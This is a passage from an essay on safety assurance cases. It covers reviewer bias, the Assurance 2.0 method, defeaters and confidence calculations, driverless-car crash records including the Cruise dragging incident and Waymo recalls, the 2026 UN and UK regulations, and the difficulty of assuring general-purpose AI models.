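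The bias may also affect the regulator. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's concern that a regulator who follows the applicant's argument may adopt the applicant's way of thinking instead of acting as an opponent. Peter Ladkin, another participant, asked why the engineers who check compliance in civil aviation do not suffer badly from the same bias.

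Ladkin's question suggests that the problem is wider than safety cases, because any regulator who relies on the applicant's evidence is exposed to it. The Boeing 737 MAX, for example, was regulated under largely prescriptive rules and still entered service with an optimistic assumption about its pilots. The question doesn't refute the objection, though, since neither man offered a measurement of the bias in either group.

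Starting safety work late makes the bias worse. Leveson observes in *Cost-Effective Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that this work often starts too late and concentrates on compliance. Once the design is finished, acting on a serious objection is expensive, so the writer has a strong reason to find an answer to it instead.

### Fallacies in published safety cases

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues examined the logic of three published cases. These covered a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft in European airspace, a Swiss store for radioactive waste, and, in a preliminary argument, the management of all European airspace as one system. Two reviewers worked through each case separately, then agreed on which of their comments identified real fallacies.

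| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Agreed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced vertical distance | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste | 3, one later withdrawn | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

The most common fault in the first case was irrelevant evidence. For example, four statements were offered as evidence that the design of flight crew training was valid. Three of them were only statements that somebody had specified parts of the training, which does not show that the training works. The argument in the whole-airspace case was that all the areas were safe together because each was safe on its own. It left out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to a colleague in the next area.

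A single competent reviewer can miss many of the fallacies in an assurance case. Of the 45 fallacies the two reviewers found, only 8 appear on both lists. In the first case, all four shared findings were uses of irrelevant evidence, and the reviewers agreed on none of the 13 fallacies of other types.

The study is limited because Greenwell and colleagues chose three cases that non-specialists could follow, two of them preliminary, and judged the arguments rather than the safety of the systems. They then compiled a list of 33 fallacies for reviewers to look for, leaving out wishful thinking because hardly anyone would write it into a safety argument. That omission is reasonable for a list of textual errors, but it means the list would not have helped reviewers catch the assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway.

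### Whether assurance cases improve safety

There is little evidence that assurance cases reduce accidents. Sujan et al. (2016) cite studies, including Leveson's, that suggest a lack of evidence that safety cases are an effective regulatory tool. The UK Ministry of Defence nevertheless describes the concept as best practice in its guidance.

It would be difficult to test directly whether safety cases reduce accidents. Serious accidents are rare, and an industry that adopts safety cases after a disaster usually changes its equipment, training and inspections as well. If accidents then decline, nobody can tell how much the safety cases contributed. Researchers could more easily give several teams the same design with known hazards hidden in it, ask half of them to write a safety case and the rest to follow a standard, and count the hazards each team finds. This experiment would show whether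 writing a safety case helps teams find hazards, but not whether an organisation under financial pressure would act on their findings.

### The five steps of Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby largely accept the critics' diagnosis, and name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in assurance. Their method, Assurance 2.0, first limits arguments to five kinds of step, whereas a free-form case can connect claims in any way the writer likes.

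| Step | What it does | Example from the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "Safe for pedestrians" becomes "at most one strike in ten million operating hours" |
| Substitution | Replaces one claim with another that implies it | All the buses brake in time if the tested bus does |
| Decomposition | Divides a claim into parts | The route is safe if each stretch of it is safe |
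| Calculation | Works out one value from others | The total strike rate is the sum of the rates for each cause |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects a record to a claim about what it contains | The trial log shows that the bus stopped within seven metres every time |

Steps should generally be deductive: if the subclaims are true, the parent claim must be true. A side-claim states the condition that makes this so. For the substitution in the table, the side-claim is that all the buses have the same brakes, tyres and software as the tested one. For the decomposition, it is that the stretches cover the whole route and that nothing dangerous arises where they meet. Writing that side-claim for European airspace would have required thinking about aircraft crossing from one area to the next.

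Bloomfield and Rushby also require the argument to be indefeasible, meaning that nobody can think of new information that would change its conclusion. This is a stricter test than high confidence. An assessor may be 99 per cent sure that the street survey is complete, but the survey fails the test if the assessor can easily imagine a new tram line or school gate that would overturn it.

### Defeaters

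A defeater is a recorded doubt about a step in the case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a recording in which the shuttle labels a crawling child as a bag. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim without showing that it is false, such as the discovery that the test team used only daytime pictures.

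Engineers can attach a doubt, called a defeater, to any part of the argument and answer it with a further argument. Rushby and Bloomfield want the search for defeaters to be as systematic as hazard analysis. They want answered defeaters kept in the file so that a later reviewer with the same doubt can read the reply. They also recommend countercases, which argue for the opposite of the top claim. Eliminative argumentation extends this approach to the whole case. Engineers start from the claim that the shuttle is unsafe and try to refute every reason for believing it.

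This is a direct reply to Leveson, because it makes challenging the case part of building it. But a finished Assurance 2.0 case may still contain unanswered defeaters if somebody has accepted them as remaining risks. The ministry's team did much the same when it classed the Nimrod's fire hazard as tolerable. As a partial remedy, *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record of each doubt, with the reasons for raising or dismissing it and the assumptions behind those reasons. A reviewer can then check why a doubt was dismissed, and reopen it if the assumptions change.

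### One step of the shuttle's case

Assurance 2.0 separates what a test measured from what the maker wants to conclude. For conventional software, Bloomfield and Rushby use the example of MC/DC, a thorough form of testing. The measured claim is that the tests found no errors, and the useful claim is that the program has no unreachable code. The theory of MC/DC testing explains why the second claim follows from the first. A "theory" here is a standard argument, preferably approved in advance, that engineers can reuse in many cases.

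The rule that lets the shuttle drive through carrier bags depends on a step of this kind:

- Useful claim: in service, the learned component mislabels at most one in 10,000 small-looking people as a bag.
  - Measured claim: it mislabelled nobody in 30,000 test scenes.
  - Theory: if n independent tests represent conditions in service, and none fails, there is 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most 3/n.
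  - Side-claim 1: the scenes are independent of one another.
  - Side-claim 2: the scenes represent what the shuttle will meet in service.
  - Defeater 1, against side-claim 1: many scenes may be frames from the same recording.
  - Defeater 2, against side-claim 2: the component may recognise dummies and simulated children more easily than real ones.

The first defeater matters because 3,000 recordings with ten nearly identical frames each would count as only 3,000 tests, which would support a rate of one in 1,000. The maker can answer it with a log showing that the testers arranged every scene separately and used one frame from each. The maker cannot answer the second defeater, because most of the scenes use dummies or simulation and nobody has a theory of how the component's response to a dummy relates to its response to a child.

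Evidence supports a claim to the extent that it would be less likely if the claim were false. Suppose a good component mislabels one small-looking person in 100,000. It would pass all 30,000 scenes about 74 per cent of the time. A bad component that mislabels 50 in 100,000 would pass them all about three times in ten million. A clean result is therefore about 2.4 million times as likely from the good component, which looks decisive.

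Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that dummies are easy for the bad component and it passes as often as the good one. Its overall chance of passing is then about 7.4 per cent, and the good component is only ten times as likely to produce the clean result. An assessor who began with even odds ends up 91 per cent confident that the component is good. Further scenes with dummies cannot raise this figure, because a bad component that handles dummies easily would pass those too.

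Bloomfield and Rushby use "confirmation measures" to express this kind of comparison as a number. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that they give no threshold for how strong the evidence must be. In its worked example, the paper assumes one remaining doubt is minor and follows their advice to ignore such a doubt when weighing the evidence. If the shuttle's assessor treated the doubt about dummies that way, the reported ratio would be 2.4 million instead of ten.

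### Combining confidence across a whole case

The earlier figure of 80 per cent confidence in the shuttle's strike rate came from adding doubts. Suppose the 20 per cent doubt consisted of 5 per cent for the learned component behind the guard, 5 per cent for the street survey and 10 per cent for the bag rule, half of which came from the test scenes. If the dummies raise that half from 5 to 9 per cent, the total doubt is 24 per cent and confidence falls to 76 per cent. Multiplying the four levels of confidence instead gives 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.91, or 78 per cent.

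The two methods nearly agree here because there are only four doubts. They diverge as claims accumulate.

| Claims that must all be true | Confidence in each | Multiplying confidence | Adding doubts | Confidence in the weakest claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| 20 | 99% | 82% | 80% | 99% |
| 20 | 95% | 36% | 0% | 95% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% | 0% | 99% |

Adding the doubts gives the lowest possible confidence, however the doubts are related. A result of zero means that the method can't guarantee any confidence, not that the case is certainly wrong. Multiplying the confidences is correct if the doubts are independent. The last column gives the highest possible confidence, which applies if the other claims can be false only when the weakest one is. In the bottom row, the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 99 per cent, depending on how the doubts are related, which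 an assessor can rarely measure.

If one mistake about the market would make three claims in an assurance case false together, the case has fewer separate ways to fail, so confidence in it is higher than the product of the confidences in the individual claims. Shared causes have the opposite effect on a pair of safety channels, making the pair less reliable than multiplying their failure probabilities would imply.

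The total doubt also depends on how finely the writer divides the argument. If ten claims each receive 99 per cent confidence, adding their doubts gives 10 per cent. An assessor who has not thought about the parts might give 99 per cent confidence to one broad claim covering the same ground, leaving only 1 per cent doubt. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour.

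Counting doubts instead of estimating probabilities can also mislead. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes "Baconian probability", which reports how many doubts, or "defeaters", have been answered out of the total. A case with two doubts, one trivial and answered, the other serious and unanswered, scores 1|2. If its author adds ten trivial doubts and answers them all, the score becomes 11|12, although the serious doubt is still unanswered.

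*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) repeats Bloomfield and Rushby's view that no single measurement can express confidence in a case. They look separately at the strength of the positive argument, the search for defeaters and the remaining doubts. They also describe a "chain of confidence", which estimates how wrong a claim might be if it is wrong, much as the inevitable-doubt bound does for accident rates. For the shuttle's town, knowing that the largest single doubt concerns children and dummies is more useful than a total of 76 per cent, because the town can act on that doubt.

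### Checking cases with software and language models

*Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, 2016) notes that reviewing a long case by hand takes expensive expertise, and proposes using software to find fallacies. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* applies a logic-programming engine to Assurance 2.0 cases. Software of this kind could detect that one branch of the shuttle's case limits the service to daylight while another relies on evidence from night driving, but it could not detect that the town is planning a tram line.

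Such an engine needs claims in a formal language, but people usually write them in prose. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby expect language models to help greatly with the translation. Their toolset, Clarissa, already helps engineers choose a theory and fit it to a particular case, although some of the software from the wider research programme is still immature. Somebody has to check the translations, because the engine can reason correctly about a mistranslated claim. For example, "The bus brakes for people in the road" might become a rule about people already in the road, which would omit a child about to step off the kerb.

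Language models could also suggest defeaters. In the study by Greenwell and colleagues, two human reviewers' findings overlapped so little that a model might find something new even if it is an imperfect reviewer. Having the same model draft the argument and then criticise it would be less useful, since it may overlook the same things both times. Drafting with models also makes long cases easier to produce, and people are already failing to read the ones they have.

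A maker can test any reviewer, human or machine, by planting errors in a copy of the case. If the reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted errors, a clean report on the real case is weak evidence that the case has no errors. Even finding all 20 would be only moderately reassuring, because planted errors may be easier to find than errors the maker has not thought of.

### When no theory links the tests to the street

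Bloomfield and Rushby say that AI evaluation lacks theories that lead "from something measured to something useful". They think random testing, robustness checks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) give very little confidence. Assurance 2.0 requires the shuttle's maker to state that a theory about dummies is missing, but it does not supply one.

The maker could try to close the gap by photographing real toddlers, with their parents beside them, from a parked bus. If the component labelled all of 3,000 toddlers correctly, the maker could be 95 per cent confident that it mislabels at most one in 1,000. The bus meets small-looking people 2 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour, so the strike rate could still be as high as 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, twice the limit for the whole bus. Labelling ten times as many correctly would lower the bound to the required level, but only for toddlers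 seen from a parked bus in the same conditions.

Indefeasibility is also hard to achieve in an open environment, where anyone can imagine a new costume or pushchair that would confuse the component. Assessors who apply the test strictly will probably have to reject every demanding claim about a learned component on a public street. Under a "practical" version, somebody has to decide which imaginable cases to consider, and Assurance 2.0 leaves that to judgement.

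Developers can also change the design so that the argument no longer depends on the missing theory. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer arguments from design to arguments from probability. A civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like a bomb because its core does not contain enough fissile material. That is a much stronger reason than a calculation that a meltdown would be very unlikely to produce the necessary arrangement. The shuttle's maker can similarly remove the bag rule. No label from the learned component could then stop the guard from braking, the doubts about the rule would disappear, and confidence in the claimed strike rate would rise from 76 to 90 per cent. The drawback is that passengers would again have to wait for a carrier bag to blow past.

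## What driverless cars show about the four views

The shuttle is hypothetical, but driverless taxis have carried the public in American cities since 2020. They use learned components and new technology on open streets, so the four views should apply to them too. Waymo, the one large operator that publishes its mileage, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. A good safety record can't show which view is right, because operators mix guards, component tests, gradual expansion and safety cases. Failures are more useful because we can ask which method should have caught each one.

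### Three meanings of "safe enough"

The lowest bar in common use is parity with the average driver, an average that includes people who are drunk, tired or reading their phones. Waymo defends this comparison by saying it shows how its cars change today's roads. It also cites modelling by the RAND Corporation in which deploying slightly-better-than-human cars early prevented more harm than waiting for much better ones. That argument is about total harm and doesn't address whether the people who gain are the people who bear the risk. Streetsblog USA (2026), a site about walking and transit, calls the human bar "way too low" in a headline.

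British law and the new United Nations (UN) rules both use a higher standard, the careful and competent driver. Suppose that impaired and distracted drivers cause half of all injury crashes in a tenth of the miles. Everybody else then crashes at 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or 56 per cent, of the average rate. A car with a crash rate 30 per cent below average would be safer than the average driver but would fail this higher standard. The standard is also hard to measure, because nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive. Waymo therefore compares its software, in individual scenarios, with a model of a driver who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict".

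Bloomfield and Rushby expect the public to want an even stricter standard, perhaps 100 or 1,000 times better than human drivers. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road safety officials, criticizes this attitude in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, saying that people have expected flawless machines while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

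### The published comparisons with human drivers

Waymo compares its crashes with police-reported crashes on ordinary streets in the same areas. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the injury figures for human driving to allow for unreported crashes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made an independent comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, counted liability claims instead of crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises Swiss Re's results.

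| Analysis | Driverless miles | Outcome | Reduction against human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Crashes with any injury | 82% |
| IIHS | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | Crashes worth reporting to police | 68% (95% interval 60–75%) |
| IIHS | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | Crashes with a nonfatal injury | 81% (68–89%) |
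| Swiss Re with Waymo | 25.3 million | Property damage claims | 88% |
| Swiss Re with Waymo | 25.3 million | Bodily injury claims | 92% |

The 95 per cent in the first row is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 or so that human drivers would have had. If we treat the human rate as exact, three crashes are compatible with a true reduction of 85 to 99 per cent. Swiss Re also compared Waymo with people driving recent car models, which have better safety equipment. The reductions shrank only to 86 and 90 per cent.

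In the years that the IIHS studied, operators had to report tiny scrapes that no ordinary driver would mention. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the accounts of 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22 per cent. These answers are judgements, but operators mentioned police involvement in their filings for 68 per cent of the crashes marked "yes" and only 16 per cent of those marked "no".

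The two main analyses differ considerably on how often human drivers crash. Waymo's benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.49, without adjusting for unreported crashes and over much wider urban areas. Compared with the lower figure, Waymo's current rate of 0.67 is a reduction of 55 per cent instead of 82. That comparison is unfair to Waymo because its own crashes are counted much more completely than human drivers' crashes. It suggests that the reduction is real but that its size is much less certain. The IIHS results also varied by city, with 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 3 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

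Empty cars complicate the injury figures because a crash involving one puts fewer people at risk. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, looked at the more severe driverless crashes of all operators and found an injury in 28 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for human drivers. Counting only occupied cars raised the driverless figure to 44 per cent, so empty cars explained about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags fire whether or not anybody is on board, and that crashes with an airbag deployment were also 82 per cent less frequent. This is a good answer for Waymo's overall record, but studies that count only injuries still have the problem.

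The benefit is uneven across types of crash. The table shows crashes with any injury in Waymo's analysis.

| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |

In most rear-end crashes involving a driverless car, another vehicle hits it from behind. Jang found that automated cars struck another vehicle about 0.12 times for each time they were struck (95 per cent interval 0.05 to 0.23), whereas for human drivers the ratio is 1. Teoh and colleagues estimated that Waymo's cars were struck from behind 40 per cent less often per mile than human-driven ones, though the interval just includes no difference. There is therefore no sign that the braking of Waymo's cars leads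 more drivers to hit them, although abrupt braking could produce a ratio like Jang's.

The independent study has too little data on pedestrian crashes to be useful. It includes only one involving Waymo, which is compatible with anything from a 97 per cent reduction to a 69 per cent increase. Waymo's own analysis includes seven and is much stronger evidence, though it is not independent. Waymo publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis.

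The claim for the shuttle is far stricter than any of this. If Waymo's cars average 15 miles per hour, they have driven about 18 million hours, and their seven pedestrian injuries work out to roughly four per ten million hours. Human drivers would have caused about 51 in ten million hours. The shuttle's maker promises one strike in that time, with or without an injury. A slow bus on a fixed route should hit fewer people than a taxi in city traffic, but confirming the maker's figure would take 30 million strike-free hours, which is longer than even the largest driverless record in the table.

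### What the record can say about deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the 50 million driverless miles they studied. Human drivers in the same areas were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, a rate that would produce about 1.1 in 50 million miles. A fleet no safer than human drivers would therefore have had a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes over that distance.

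The longer record is still inconclusive. At the same human rate, we would expect about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. Waymo's cars have been in some fatal crashes since 2024. In one, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. Even if there had been only two fatal crashes by June 2026, a fleet that was only as safe as human drivers would have had a 6 per cent chance of having two or fewer. Waymo says that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

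Serious injuries are the nearest substitute, and the fall from 58 to three is encouraging. But deaths may not fall in proportion. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced each driver with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Because people had caused all of these crashes, the test couldn't include deaths that only a machine would cause. Analysts have raised another limit, which is that the cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

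### Waymo's approach to its safety case

Waymo decides whether a car is fit to release using a "safety framework" and a safety case whose top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk. It makes this decision before crash statistics are available, and does not treat those statistics as proof that the car was fit to release.

1. Engineers divide the possible hazards along several dimensions, covering the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and the way the company runs the service.
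2. They set acceptance criteria and choose tests for each.
3. They assess every new version of the software against the criteria before approving it.
4. A separate analysis, the safety case proper, examines whether this process is itself adequate.
5. Crash data from the road then check whether the earlier judgement was right.

This has the form of a whole-system argument, and its fifth step is the continued checking that the fourth view requires. Outsiders can examine the argument only to a limited extent. Waymo's public summary gives no thresholds for the acceptance criteria, so they can't tell how close a rejected version came to passing or look for the defeaters that reviewers accepted as remaining risk.

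Waymo's growth is also a test of the view that confidence should come from operation. According to the company's figures, which Teoh and colleagues reproduce, its driverless cars covered 0.14 million miles in Los Angeles in 2023 and 5.03 million in 2024. This was a 36-fold increase, whereas the shuttle's authorities let each stage run for only twice the earlier total. The miles already driven in Los Angeles could not have justified such an increase on their own. Most of the confidence had to come from other cities and from evidence gathered before release, along with a reason to believe that both applied to the new streets.

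The later results support that belief on average. Waymo (2026) reports that in its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, a city with its own road layouts, injury crashes were 86 per cent below the human benchmark. But Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software and hardware versions, because splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse. The total therefore can't show whether the newest version is worse than the last.

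### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked hard, hit her and stopped. Then it pulled over towards the kerb with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Engineers whom Cruise hired to investigate found that the software had lost track of her and mistaken the impact for a collision from the side. The software was designed to leave the traffic lane after such a collision.

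California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. Cruise halted its whole driverless fleet, recalled 950 cars and later paid federal penalties over its incomplete reports. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

The hazard was in the car's fallback behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby insist that an assurance case must cover what a system does after something has gone wrong. Here, a conventional rule would have been enough: after hitting anything that might be a person, the car stays still until somebody has looked. SACE should have led to the same rule, since one row of its table of situations, beliefs and decisions would read "person under the car, car believes there is none, car moves". Writing that row requires somebody to think of a person being under the car, but it doesn't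 require understanding a neural network.

Better training of the perception component might have helped, but only if the developers had thought to collect images of people lying against a bumper. Gradual expansion could limit the number of cars exposed to the fault but was unlikely to reveal it earlier. Its other safeguard is to stop the fleet after a serious event, but Cruise's cars kept carrying passengers for three weeks afterwards. The fourth view covers the company's silence about the dragging, because it treats the operator's honesty as part of the system. A comparison with human crash rates would not have settled the matter either, because Cruise did not publish the mileage needed to make one.

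### School buses and the recalls of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 somebody filmed a Waymo car in Atlanta driving round a school bus stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. American drivers must wait for such a bus because children may be crossing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicles, opened an investigation in October. In Austin, cameras on school buses recorded about twenty similar violations in the autumn term, some of them after Waymo had updated its software to try to fix the problem. The school district asked Waymo to keep its cars away while children were boarding, and Waymo declined. In December Waymo recalled the software of more than 3,000 cars, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened its own investigation the following month.

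Waymo said nobody was hurt, so these events add nothing to its injury record. An operator who relied on accident-free miles would have counted each trip as evidence of safety. A guard that measures distances would not have intervened, because the road beside the bus was clear. It would have needed to recognise the lights and the stop arm, which is the kind of perception that simple guards are meant to avoid.

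The second view had the best chance before release. The rule is in the traffic code, the situation is common, and a developer who followed AMLAS could have written a measurable requirement and tested it on thousands of scenes. Once the cars were in service, the fourth view offered a suitable safety performance indicator, the number of stopped school buses passed illegally per thousand met. The Austin district in effect ran this indicator for Waymo with its own cameras. Human drivers often commit the same offence, but their counts can't be compared with Waymo's because nobody knows how many stopped buses each group met.

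A collision in January 2026 is harder to judge. A child ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo car hit the child, causing minor injuries. Teoh and colleagues mention that the NTSB is investigating. Waymo said its car had braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6 and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at 14.

If those figures are right, the car reacted better than a competent driver would have. They do not show that it drove as a careful driver would, because the model starts from the same speed and estimates only how quickly a person would respond. A careful driver who passes parked vehicles outside a school as children arrive may already be going more slowly. The shuttle's written rule covers that earlier choice by setting a speed of 10 km/h beside parked vehicles, whereas the car was travelling at 17 miles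 per hour (about 27 km/h).

Other failures are easier to assign to one view. In May 2025 Waymo recalled about 1,200 cars after a series of low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. The simple guard is meant to stop the car for solid objects without identifying them, although a thin chain may reflect too little laser light for a crude sensor to detect. The same month, Amazon-owned Zoox recalled 270 vehicles after one of them wrongly predicted another car's movement in Las Vegas. A distance guard can catch that kind of error only late.

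In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation, and so many asked at once that stationary cars blocked junctions. Tests of one car at one dark junction would not have exposed this problem. Waymo also suspended its Atlanta service because of flooding, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Both cases show the need for the claim, in the shuttle's whole-system argument, that the vehicle recognises when it has left its ODD and stops somewhere safe. For a fleet, this claim must hold for hundreds of vehicles at the same time.

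### The United Nations rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two instruments on automated driving. The first, UN Regulation 185, falls under a 1958 agreement whose members approve vehicles before sale and generally accept one another's approvals. The second, a Global Technical Regulation, falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes countries, such as the United States, that do not approve vehicles in advance. Both cover systems that drive without constant human attention (Inside Global Tech, 2026) and exclude ordinary driver assistance. The UN Regulation applies to buses as well as cars, so it would cover the shuttle.

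A manufacturer has to show that its system is free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The rules set no permitted failure rate. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which reproduces records of the negotiations, reports a co-chair's explanation that the drafts depend less on strict tests with pass marks than on a safety management system, a safety case, and monitoring and reporting in service. Manufacturers must also test their systems, which makes four main duties:

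- The manufacturer runs a safety management system, meaning an organised way of finding and controlling risks from design to retirement, and UN News (2026) says that auditors must check it.
- It writes a safety case for the whole driving task.
- It tests the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and shows that the test environments are credible.
- It monitors vehicles in service and reports what it finds. Each vehicle also carries a recorder for safety data.

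The duty of credible testing bears directly on the shuttle's dummies. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a proposal from June to make manufacturers document the scope and limits of every simulation tool. A manufacturer required to state that its simulated toddlers might be easier to recognise than real ones would at least have recorded the defeater. The proposal also calls for a description of how the system responds to failures, including fallbacks, redundancy and diversity, which are the first view's tools.

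Overall, the rules adopt the fourth view but leave much of its difficulty to the people who apply them. The draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. It lets each manufacturer explain how it has applied the concept and doesn't presume that any approach is better than another. One manufacturer might compare crash rates while another compares reaction times in simulated emergencies, and an authority would have to decide whether the two had met the same standard. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows that the drafters were still restructuring the guidance after the vote and planned to present it again in September 2026.

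The 1958 agreement gives its members six months to object to a new regulation. An earlier one, on automated lane keeping, passed in June 2020 and took effect in January 2021, so Regulation 185 should take effect in early 2027. Under the 1998 agreement, the vote adds the technical regulation to a global registry, but manufacturers do not have to follow it until a country writes it into national law. Countries that voted for it must begin that process but may decide against adoption. China told the negotiators that its own version would add more detailed provisions. Published accounts of the starting date are misleading. Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), for example, says that the rules would enter into force in roughly one month, without separating the two agreements.

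### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, passed in May 2024, requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads in Great Britain must be safer with these vehicles than without them. The second aim matters because cars that individually drive well could still do harm overall, for example by blocking ambulances.

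Every authorised vehicle must have a company that is responsible for how it drives. Where nobody on board is in charge, as on the shuttle, a licensed operator must oversee the journeys. The government can demand information, fine companies and suspend authorisations, and the Act makes it a crime to give false or incomplete safety information. It also creates inspectors to investigate incidents and learn from them without assigning blame. These provisions address the organisational part of the Cruise case fairly closely.

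Britain has therefore also chosen the fourth view, with a legal structure for checking that the argument still holds after deployment. The choice is not yet tested, as ministers planned to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027, with trials of driverless taxis and buses before then. The meaning of "careful and competent" also depends on the principles and on how officials apply them. Gardner (2026), a British lawyer, expects the UN rules to make driverless vehicles easier to introduce by providing a common approach to approval.

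### The American position in late 2026

Most of the driverless miles discussed here were driven in the United States, which has the least federal control before deployment. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which cover parts such as brakes, lights and airbags. No federal standard tests how well the software drives, and no federal rule requires a safety case. NHTSA can investigate a suspected defect and press for a recall, as it did with the gates and the school buses.

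This approach comes closest to the third view, because confidence rests largely on what happens on the road. But it omits conditions that make the third view defensible. Federal rules don't set stages for expansion or require anyone to state beforehand how confident they are in the cars. They don't even require operators to report their mileage, which is needed to turn crash counts into rates. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says that these cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but that the data system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Some states fill part of the gap. California issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and public service, and it stopped Cruise by suspending the company's permits.

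US federal policy was still changing in 2026. Covington (2026), a law firm, describes a regulator that wants to free manufacturers from old rules that no longer serve safety. NHTSA raised its crash-reporting thresholds in June 2025, which spares researchers many trivial scrapes, and has since asked to continue a reduced version of the reporting for three more years. American negotiators supported the UN rules, and NHTSA (2026) invited comments on the draft of those rules, partly to decide how it might relate to future domestic action. If the United States adopted the technical regulation, a driverless taxi company would for the first time have to give the federal government an argument for its safety before carrying its first passenger.

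## Whether a general-purpose model can have an assurance case

Habli and colleagues define a general-purpose model as one that its developer creates without explicitly considering the final system that will contain it. One example is a large language model, a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text to produce more text. Unlike a company building driverless taxis, the developer of such a model does not know what its customers will use it for. The same model may draft a lawyer's letter, check a prescription or write software for a power station. It may also work as an agent, using tools such as a web browser to carry out long tasks with little supervision.

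Opacity makes any learned component hard to specify and verify. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that with a general-purpose model, the five earlier steps from environment to assurance case are difficult too. A developer that doesn't know the application can't describe the environment, write the system requirements, analyse the hazards, or write and validate the safety requirements. A language model's developer has no equivalent of the route, speed limit and survey of pedestrians that the shuttle's maker had.

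### Assuring only the application

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that whoever builds the application has to do this work. They compare this to how the FAA certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but approves software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. The software still has to be of good general quality, like the metal in a wing. They find that much of the discussion of AI assurance is about this general quality. They think general claims about a model can be useful, and want model developers to ask which claims would help the people who build applications.

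Developers have mostly published safety frameworks rather than assurance cases. These are rules for managing the most severe risks from their models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first to September 2023 and counts twelve. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains their logic: if a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place or delay the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well.

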